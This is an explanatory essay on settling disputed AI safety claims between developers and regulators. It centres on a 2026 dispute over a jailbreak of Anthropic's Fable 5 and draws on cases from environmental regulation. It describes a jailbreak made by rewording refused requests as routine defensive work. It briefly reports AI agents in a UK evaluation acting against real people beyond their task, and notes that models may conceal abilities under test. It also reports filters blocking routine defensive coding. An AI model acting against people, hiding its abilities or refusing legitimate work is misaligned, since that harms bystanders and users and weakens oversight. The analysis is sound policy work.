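# Resolving disputed technical safety claims between AI developers and regulators

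## Which technical safety claims are disputed and why they stay disputed

AI developers and regulators often disagree about matters of fact. A company tests a new model and concludes that it is safe to release, but regulators run other tests, or read the same results differently, and conclude that it is not. A disputed technical claim is a statement about how an AI system behaves, or what it could cause, that the developer and regulator judge differently and that evidence could support or weaken. Regulators of drugs, pesticides and nuclear reactors faced the same problem decades earlier, and people in those fields tried or proposed settling the facts jointly through methods such as expert panels, court-like hearings and shared experiments.

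The developers are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A regulator is any public body that can restrict, examine or penalise an AI system. California is a regulator because its law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework.

Two government institutes test AI models but lack comparable powers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British science department, has examined frontier models before release since its founding in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on goodwill. It lost access in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from UK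 AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. According to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but CAISI here refers to it under both names. It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a role in the administration's testing of models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reported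 that it had no permanent head and no longer published its research. Two former officials also said that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could distort its findings, while others expect it to bring the center more influence and funding.

### Five kinds of claim

Some disputes concern what a model can do. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a practice network for attackers) that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. Such a result leaves little room for dispute, but comparisons between models leave more. AISI estimates on its website that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For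 most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. If a developer argues that restricting its product achieves little because others can soon do the same, the argument depends on the accuracy of such estimates.

Other disputes concern how well a safeguard holds. A safeguard, such as an automatic filter on requests and answers, is meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past it. The closest current example is the US government's order to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5, where the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether one flagged technique was dangerous.

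What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation reported in August 2026, AI agents in a small number of runs took sustained action against real people that went beyond their assigned task, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer and a regulator could disagree about whether those few runs reveal a disposition or a quirk of the test.

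The same episode raises the question of what caused the incident. The testers had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker. One can blame the model, its instructions or the environment, and each explanation implies a different remedy and a different responsible party.

Finally, a regulator may ask whether a company kept a published commitment, the question behind a complaint against OpenAI in California. This is hard to settle when the commitment is vague, because no test of a model can establish whether its developer broke a promise with no measurable content. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below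 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development. The scoring involves judgement and measures documents rather than conduct, but the documents are what a regulator has to enforce. Stelling and colleagues also note that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear.

### Missing evidence and clean tests

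The developer holds most of the evidence: the model, its training records, internal tests and usage logs. What outsiders learn depends largely on what the company releases. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that led to them. Outsiders still can't determine the cause, although Microsoft could presumably explain much of it.

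Governments withhold evidence too. Anthropic complained that officials had shown it almost none of the evidence behind the Fable 5 order, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. The Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but still had not released it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer that cannot see how officials test is unlikely to find out why their result differs from its own.

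Even when both sides see all the evidence, they can disagree about why a test found no danger. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability elicitation. Better tools, more attempts and more skilled prompting can all raise a score, so weak elicitation understates what the model can do. The model may even conceal an ability under test, which Stelling and colleagues list among the special difficulties of AI risk management. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much more informative than one that doesn't. Strong elicitation also carries risks. After its incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened control of internet access before resuming most of its work. Such controls protect bystanders, but they may also leave the tested agent with fewer tools than a real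 attacker would give it.

Safeguard tests have a related weakness, which a short calculation makes plain. Let testers draw *n* harmful requests at random from some large collection, and let each have the same unknown probability *p* of getting past the safeguard. If none of the *n* gets past, how large could *p* still be? The chance of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would still occur one time in twenty:

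(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 300 trials and no failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1% (0.99% without the approximation). A developer can therefore truthfully report 300 attempts without a failure while the safeguard lets through almost one harmful request in a hundred, or about a thousand a month if 100,000 such requests arrive each month. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

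Even this bound covers only the collection the testers sampled from. Attackers try a wording, see how close it came, change it and try again, rather than sampling at random. Once something works, they can reuse it or pass it on. A safeguard that stops 99.99% of a random sample may therefore stop almost nothing that a practised attacker sends after a week's work. It is just as easy to read too much into a single working jailbreak. A regulator who has one knows that the failure rate is above zero, but not how many people would have found the jailbreak or what harm they could have done with it.

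### Questions that science cannot answer

In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. His best-known example is the effect of low doses of radiation. A high dose of X-rays, 30 roentgens, doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setters then accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Checking this directly would take about eight billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

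Weinberg's second example was very rare accidents. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by combining the known failure rates of components, and got figures around one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted these figures, partly because nobody could prove that the list of possible failures was complete. Nor could anyone check them by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even if those ten million reactor-years passed without an accident, the 3/*n* rule would only bound the rate at three in ten million per reactor per year, three times the engineers' estimate.

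Weinberg used the word in three senses. Some questions are too expensive to answer, some concern subjects too variable to predict, such as how one particular person will behave, and some concern values rather than facts. A reply in the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, proposed a further distinction between questions that science can never answer and questions that it cannot answer yet. This distinction seems right, and it matters for AI. How often a given jailbreak works is a question that could be answered but hasn't been yet. Whether a model will help cause a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened looks much more like the reactor problem.

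It helps to separate a dispute into measurement, extrapolation and judgement. In the radiation case, the mutation rate at high doses was a measurement. The claim that the effect stays proportional at a dose 200 times lower was an extrapolation, and Weinberg noted experiments suggesting that it does not. Whether 170 millirems a year was acceptable was a judgement about risk. An argument over a cyber evaluation has the same three parts: how often the model completed the range, whether it would do as well against a company whose staff are fighting back, and whether the added danger is worth the benefits of release. More trials can settle the measurement, but they help less with the extrapolation and not at all with the judgement. Two parties may argue for months about the measurement when their real disagreement is about the judgement.

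In Weinberg's view, scientists often make this worse because they are reluctant to admit where their knowledge ends. In the dispute over low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to call the question unresolvable. Engineering eased the dispute over reactor emissions. New reactors emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standard allowed, so the effect of radiation at the old limit mattered much less.

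### How agencies make science, and the usual ways out

Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, attributes the persistence of such disputes to the conditions under which agencies work. Research science is done mostly by university researchers, who have no fixed deadline and answer to professional peers. Government and industry produce regulatory science, much of it unpublished, under statutory deadlines, and they answer to legislators, courts and the press. Regulatory studies often span disciplines with different ideas of a proper experiment, and the standards for judging their quality are less settled. Experts can therefore disagree honestly, because of their training or because one of them fears a false alarm more than a missed danger. High stakes also give every interested party a reason to attack the other side's assumptions, and almost any study has some that can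 be challenged. AI evaluation fits this description closely, including the unpublished studies and the time pressure.

When the parties have no agreed procedure, the agency may decide the dispute itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried this in the late 1970s with its air-quality standard for ozone. Its official advisers criticized the science behind the proposal, so the agency turned to a second, more sympathetic committee and declared some contested points to be matters of policy. It got its standard but also faced criticism from scientists and a lawsuit. In a later review, the agency let its advisers discuss those borderline points and won their support. Jasanoff attributes their support to the more open exchange, but she grants that the agency had also improved its methods by then, so the case cannot show how much the procedure alone contributed.

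Claims can also stay disputed because each side brings its own experts. In the dispute over Alar, a chemical that growers used on plants, EPA staff found a significant cancer risk and wanted it off the market, but the agency's scientific panel judged all the animal studies flawed. EPA then asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for new studies, which apparently confirmed the earlier findings. By then environmentalists suspected the panel of siding with industry, and an environmental group published its own risk assessment, based partly on studies that the panel had rejected. The assessment drew national attention, and Uniroyal withdrew the product under consumer pressure. The dispute ended before any body that both sides trusted had ruled on the risk.

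Courts review an agency's decision after it is made, and they mostly ask whether the agency followed the law and reasoned adequately from its record. An agency can therefore win in court and still be wrong about the chemical. In the ozone case, the judges called the failure to consult the official advisers fully a serious oversight, but upheld the standard because the record otherwise supported it. In the Alar case, environmental groups lost because they had not raised their claims before the agency in time. Jasanoff's cases are all American, and she chose them to illustrate her thesis that negotiation serves agencies better than confrontation. Her account of what the courts left unresolved does not depend on that thesis.

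### How much evidence should come first

Since the facts may stay uncertain for years, people also disagree about how much must be known before a government acts. One camp calls for "evidence-based AI policy". Casper and colleagues, who oppose part of its programme, quote its main statements. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them. The case for caution about regulation is serious, because a rule aimed at a danger that turns out not to exist still has drawbacks. Members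 of Congress who opposed SB 1047 warned of unintended consequences for American competitiveness.

Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose and are heavily involved in the research, some harms are much harder to measure than others, and there is no data on an unprecedented accident until it happens. They point to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times without disaster before its tenth launch. The 3/*n* reasoning supports them, because nine safe flights, even if treated as random trials, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to put off regulation. That history is a good reason to ask who profits from a delay, but it is a weaker guide to whether a particular warning is correct, because these cases were picked after the warnings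 had proved true.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues set a high bar of evidence for highly committal measures, but they also want incident reporting and evaluation. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules on what a developer may do from rules on the process it must follow, as a ban on a food ingredient differs from a duty to print nutrition facts. They argue mainly that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt the second kind, because a duty to test and disclose produces the evidence everyone says is missing. Those who want strong evidence before acting have little ground to object to that argument. The harder disagreement is over measures such as an order to withdraw a model, where waiting for better data may expose the public to harm and acting at once may penalise a company for a danger that did not exist.

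## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off access to its two newest models because officials and the company disagreed about one jailbreak. It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The controls lasted 18 days. By the end, Anthropic had a new filter and had made commitments to the government, but the government had published no finding on whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

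### From release to suspension

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyberdefence programme. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that filter requests and answers. Without the classifiers, any customer would have had something close to Mythos 5.

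Anthropic's own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards before the release, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A private bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they find, drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreak, SC Media reported. But Trajectory Labs put Fable's safeguards on an older model, Opus 4.8, and after five days of repeated attempts got it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but that somebody probably would. The company had never promised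 perfect safeguards, and it had no agreement with the government on how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is taken down.

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report in which its researchers got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it had first contacted Anthropic about the problem.

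Accounts of that Friday differ. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

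Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government did not publish the directive, its reasons or its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought that Commerce had probably sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. He argued that Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's guardrails were insufficient, which was the point the two sides disputed.

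### The case for each side

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, set out the government's case on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails between the consumer model and the cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. Sacks considered any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious.

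Other officials complained mostly about the company's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. Several sources added that the government had told the company beforehand that the release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI security. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would not have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

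The officials had a better argument than many of their critics acknowledged. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for public release. If users could easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 would be a security risk by the company's own reasoning. Officials who hear on a Thursday night that several firms have concerns also cannot know by Friday how extensive the bypass is.

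Anthropic answered that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already public. It said other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass, and that recalling every model with a weakness like this would stop almost all new releases. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

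There is no public record of the calls to settle whose account of that Friday is right. Both could be partly true. A company that calls a finding minor and asks for details may believe it is cooperating, while an official who wants the model offline by mid-afternoon may take this as a refusal.

The two sides also had reasons to distrust each other. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply-chain risk". Sacks denied any link between that fight and the export controls, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Tom's Hardware also relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If Semafor's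 source was right, the government had a second factual concern, which testing Fable's filters could not have resolved.

### What the tests showed

Amazon's report is not public. The most detailed outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers asked Fable 5 and two other Claude models to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers reworded the request as routine defensive work, they got usable output, which they turned, in several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris did not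 consider this a bypass, because defenders need this help every day.

Anthropic later conceded a little more in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), writing that the researchers had found a way past the safeguards and that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The difference may be mostly in wording, since a script can test a repair by attempting the attack. Anthropic explained that it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and that the technique had worked only on requests within this margin. On this account, the classifiers let through requests they were meant to block, but those requests were not dangerous. Fox Business had reported a much more serious failure, a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, but nothing in Moussouris's description of the report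 supports that.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws that Fable 5 had found. For the single exploit, all eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration: the small Claude Haiku 4.5, four other Claude models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes a 15 June open letter in which dozens of security professionals made a similar claim. But Moussouris, who signed it, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. That makes the letter weak evidence about this particular finding, though it is still good evidence about what current models can do in general.

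The comparison supports Anthropic on a narrow point: the output that alarmed officials gave an attacker little that other models did not already offer. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could unlock, because a task that even Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to show whether Fable 5 was using its full capabilities. Officials feared that the same wording, applied to harder code, would bring out abilities that only Mythos 5 has. A direct test would be to try the technique with Fable 5 on flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss. If Fable 5 found them, the officials' alarm was justified, and if the filters blocked every attempt, Anthropic was right to call the jailbreak minor. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post reports no test of this kind.

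The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9%. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting the higher figure takes ten times as many trials without a failure. Anthropic did not publish the number of trials. Even a 99% block rate gives little protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic monitors for repeated abuse. It also says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

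As Tom's Hardware noted, the filter screens requests and does not change the model's abilities. The system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and reproduce the exploit in Anthropic's own comparison. The repair therefore probably changed little about what a user could obtain for the examples in Amazon's report. It reduces risk only if the technique could have made Fable 5 do something that Opus 4.8 cannot, and the published tests do not establish whether it could.

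Anthropic acknowledged that its repair, a new classifier, flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but did not give a rate. Security workers had already complained at launch that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive tasks. Moussouris warned in June that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs, and in July criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold back defenders while attackers carry on.

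### CAISI's part

CAISI was the only body besides Anthropic known to have tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This claim is hard to assess because it comes from the company under examination and gives no method, number of attempts or failure rate. It also covers the safeguards as a whole, which can be very strong and still have the weakness that Amazon found.

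CAISI has not published its own account. Shortly before the dispute, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter in which the Republican senator asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI resume publishing as far as possible. The restriction apparently did not cover everything, since NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists later CAISI assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but no entry names Fable 5.

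CAISI also belongs to the department that issued the directive, so it was not neutral in the ordinary sense. If CAISI made a finding in Anthropic's favour, that finding is more credible because it went against the department's position. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that the White House had removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days. Staff who saw this might have hesitated to contradict senior officials in public, even if they had been free to publish.

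### How the dispute ended

After the order, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and a source told Fox Business that the two sides held virtual meetings every day. Anthropic, the government and Amazon reviewed the report together over the following two weeks. On 26 June the government let around 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Restoring Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards, makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the model, because they could vet 100 organisations but not the public.

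Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote publicly that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes his letter to the company, in which he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases, including releases of future models. In the quoted passages, Lutnick says little about the jailbreak and gives no verdict on Amazon's finding or Anthropic's comparison tests.

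Anthropic described its commitments in more detail, saying it would give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. The company said it would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, provide new safeguards for independent testing and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. It promised staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic presented the list as a mix of existing cooperation and new proposals, so outsiders cannot tell which items the government demanded as a condition of lifting the controls.

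These terms could prevent a repeat, since officials with early access can look for jailbreaks before a launch. But they are concessions about future conduct, and they would make equal sense whether Amazon's finding was serious or trivial. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### Missing steps and their cost

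CNAS published its proposal for a standing process on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Under the proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models, judge their severity and control what becomes public. Much of this happened in the Fable case, but late or by only one side. A joint procedure would also need evidence that both parties can see and an interim rule on what the developer may do until the facts are settled, so the table below adds both.

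| Step | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| One place to report the finding | Missing: Amazon and other firms phoned various senior officials |
| Evidence open to both parties | Late: Anthropic says it had only verbal evidence from the government when the order came |
| Reproducing the technique | Joint review of Amazon's report, but only after the order |
| Comparison with other models | Anthropic ran it alone and chose the models |
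| Test by someone other than the developer | CAISI tested old and new safeguards but published nothing |
| Agreed measure of severity | Missing: Anthropic, Amazon and others began drafting a scale afterwards |
| Interim rule | The government imposed one, a ban that took both models offline |
| Published finding | Missing |

Lack of time for testing was probably not the main obstacle. In its statement on the evening of the order, Anthropic said it had checked that other models could match the results. A joint team with Amazon's report and access to both models could plausibly have repeated that comparison, and tried the harder one, within a few days. But the parties had no agreed rule for what to do with the models during those days. Leaving Fable 5 up meant accepting an unknown risk, and Anthropic could not tighten the filter overnight because the technique looked like ordinary coding work,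 much of which a crude block would also have stopped. A short pause of Fable 5 alone, with a fixed end date and a list of tests to run, would have met the officials' immediate concern with much less disruption. There was no need to suspend Mythos 5 as well, since its users were vetted and already had the abilities that the jailbreak supposedly exposed. If officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, that called for a separate inquiry.

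The public lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5, including the NSA, lost it for at least two weeks. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The order also alarmed allies who were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warns that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

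Acting before testing also made the technical question harder to settle. By Saturday the government had shut down a major product, Sacks had accused its maker of putting sales before safety, and Anthropic had said publicly that the evidence was trivial. Either side would have lost face by changing its mind. The new filter let both avoid this, because officials could point to a repair and Anthropic could keep insisting that the repaired behaviour had been harmless.

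Other developers responded before the dispute was over. On 26 June, after conversations with officials, OpenAI initially limited its three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, but said that government access reviews should not become the long-term default. One person told Axios that the directive amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now avoid crossing the White House. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", which leaves companies unable to predict what will get a model approved or withdrawn.

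## Joint fact-finding

In joint fact-finding, the parties to a dispute frame the questions, choose the experts and oversee the study together before anyone makes the decision that depends on it. The method developed in American environmental disputes, where companies, agencies and residents would otherwise each bring their own scientists. In the Fable 5 dispute, by contrast, Anthropic, the government and Amazon reviewed the disputed report together only after the government had acted on it.

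Karl, Susskind and Wallace (2007) describe joint fact-finding in detail in *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe*. They advocate the method, and Susskind founded the Consensus Building Institute, a nonprofit whose mediators run such processes.

### The procedure, step by step

A government agency usually convenes the process, and by law the same agency usually makes the final decision. A mediator first finds out which groups the decision affects, what they want, and whether a joint study would help. The groups then pick their own representatives. Karl and colleagues set three minimum conditions: all key groups help frame the inquiry, the participants select a neutral professional to run the meetings, and the agency promises to accept a written statement from the group and to explain any departure from the group's recommendations. The agency keeps its full legal authority, which makes it easier for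 officials to agree to take part but also lets them reject a year's work as long as they explain why.

Convening can fail if people distrust whoever called the meeting or pays for it. In the early 1990s, residents of four Maine towns suspected a paper mill of causing cancer. The mill employed about 35% of the region's workforce, and a television programme had called the area "Cancer Valley". The state environment department helped set up a coalition in 1994, and the federal EPA paid, because the other participants would not have seen the mill's money as neutral. The early meetings were so confrontational that EPA brought in mediators from Susskind's institute. Participants signed the mediators' ground rules with little discussion, then rewrote them after a year, adding a time-out for domineering speakers and a list of disagreements so that the group could move on.

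Participants also decide which questions to study, and scientists help them turn a general worry into something research can answer. In Maine, some participants wanted to know whether the towns had more cancer than the rest of the state, and others wanted to know whether the mill had caused it. The group chose the first, narrower question, partly because a member with epidemiological training, who represented people on the side that wanted the second, helped the group agree. This may have been the only feasible choice, since the towns had only 15,000 people between them. But even a perfect study of that question could not have shown whether the mill was to blame, and a party that fears the answer to the main question has an obvious reason to push for a narrower one.

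The groups choose the experts by nominating candidates and objecting to them. In Maine, incomplete disclosures raised doubts about several candidates' neutrality before the coalition settled on an epidemiologist. In a dispute over farm water use in California, a mediator let the parties nominate candidates for a panel of five scientists, as well as their own technical advisers. Choosing experts is hardest in a small field, where almost everyone who knows the subject has worked for one side.

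Before the study starts, the parties and experts agree on methods, how to treat conflicting data and how they will use the results. In San Jose, a conservation district and two fishing groups threatened to sue over a flood project on the Guadalupe River, then agreed to negotiate with its four public sponsors. They first agreed on their criteria, including at least as much flood protection as the existing plan offered. A technical subcommittee then compared the alternatives and reported within seven months. Setting the criteria early makes it harder for a party to change the test once it sees it is losing. But people without technical training may accept assumptions they cannot judge.

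The experts then do the work, consulting the participants and showing them drafts. Comments on a draft can become pressure to change the result. Karl and colleagues deny that a well-managed process leads to "science by committee", but avoiding that outcome depends heavily on the mediator's skill and the scientists' firmness.

Afterwards the scientists stay to discuss what their findings imply, preferably without advocating a policy. The Maine coalition could not agree on what the epidemiologist's figures showed, and the outside peer reviewers it consulted could not agree either. Nine of the ten members of the technical subcommittee eventually backed a report, and the tenth explained his objections in a letter.

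Finally, the mediator usually drafts a single text, which records a range of interpretations where the parties still differ. The Maine coalition sent its version to every household as a newsletter. The coalition had neither confirmed nor refuted that a cancer cluster existed, nor had it settled the charge against the mill. Karl and colleagues still count the case as a success because the participants learned to work together and went on to support free health screening, radon detection and efforts to reduce smoking. That standard is reasonable for a community with many problems to solve, but an official who had to decide whether to restrict the mill would have learned very little.

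### Prince William Sound

The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Residents then formed the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council. In *Community Involvement Versus Big Oil*, the council's director, Devens (2000), recounts that Alyeska, the oil company consortium that runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and its terminal, had consistently refused to work with local citizens before the spill. In 1990 Alyeska signed a contract that guaranteed the council funding for as long as oil flowed, and the same access to Alyeska's facilities as government officials had. Devens doubts that Alyeska would have signed if Congress had not been about to require such a council by law.

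On tanker safety, the two sides at first used their own experts to argue against each other's. Their joint work began with a fairly narrow problem, after the council questioned in 1991 whether escort vessels could tow a disabled tanker. Industry, the council and agencies drafted a study together, and the shippers and the council shared the cost. A Federal Register notice (1995) lists the council, the tanker owners' association, Alyeska and the state environment department among the study group's members. According to Devens, the study led to new escort procedures and stricter performance requirements.

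A much larger study followed in 1995, when the parties disagreed about which further safety measures were worth having. The shipping companies formed a steering committee with the council, the state and the Coast Guard. The committee hired consultants from two universities and Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian firm that certifies ships. The study took 18 months and cost roughly $2 million. Several of the consultants later described it in *The Prince William Sound Risk Assessment* (Merrick, van Dorp and colleagues, 2002).

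Their main model split the chance of an accident into three parts:

P(accident) = Σ P(conditions) × P(incident | conditions) × P(accident | incident, conditions)

The sum runs over all combinations of traffic, weather and other conditions, and over all types of incident, such as an engine failure or a human error. For the first term, a simulation moved ships and weather through the sound in five-minute steps for 25 simulated years and counted how often each combination occurred. For the second, the companies provided confidential records of mechanical failures. There were no reliable local data on human error, and accidents were too rare to estimate their probability from counts, so the consultants asked experienced mariners to compare pairs of situations. In one pair, a tanker had lost propulsion in a high wind, with ice nearby in one situation but not the other. The mariners marked on a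 nine-point scale which situation was more likely to end in a collision, and by how much. The consultants converted the answers into relative probabilities and scaled them to the data they had.

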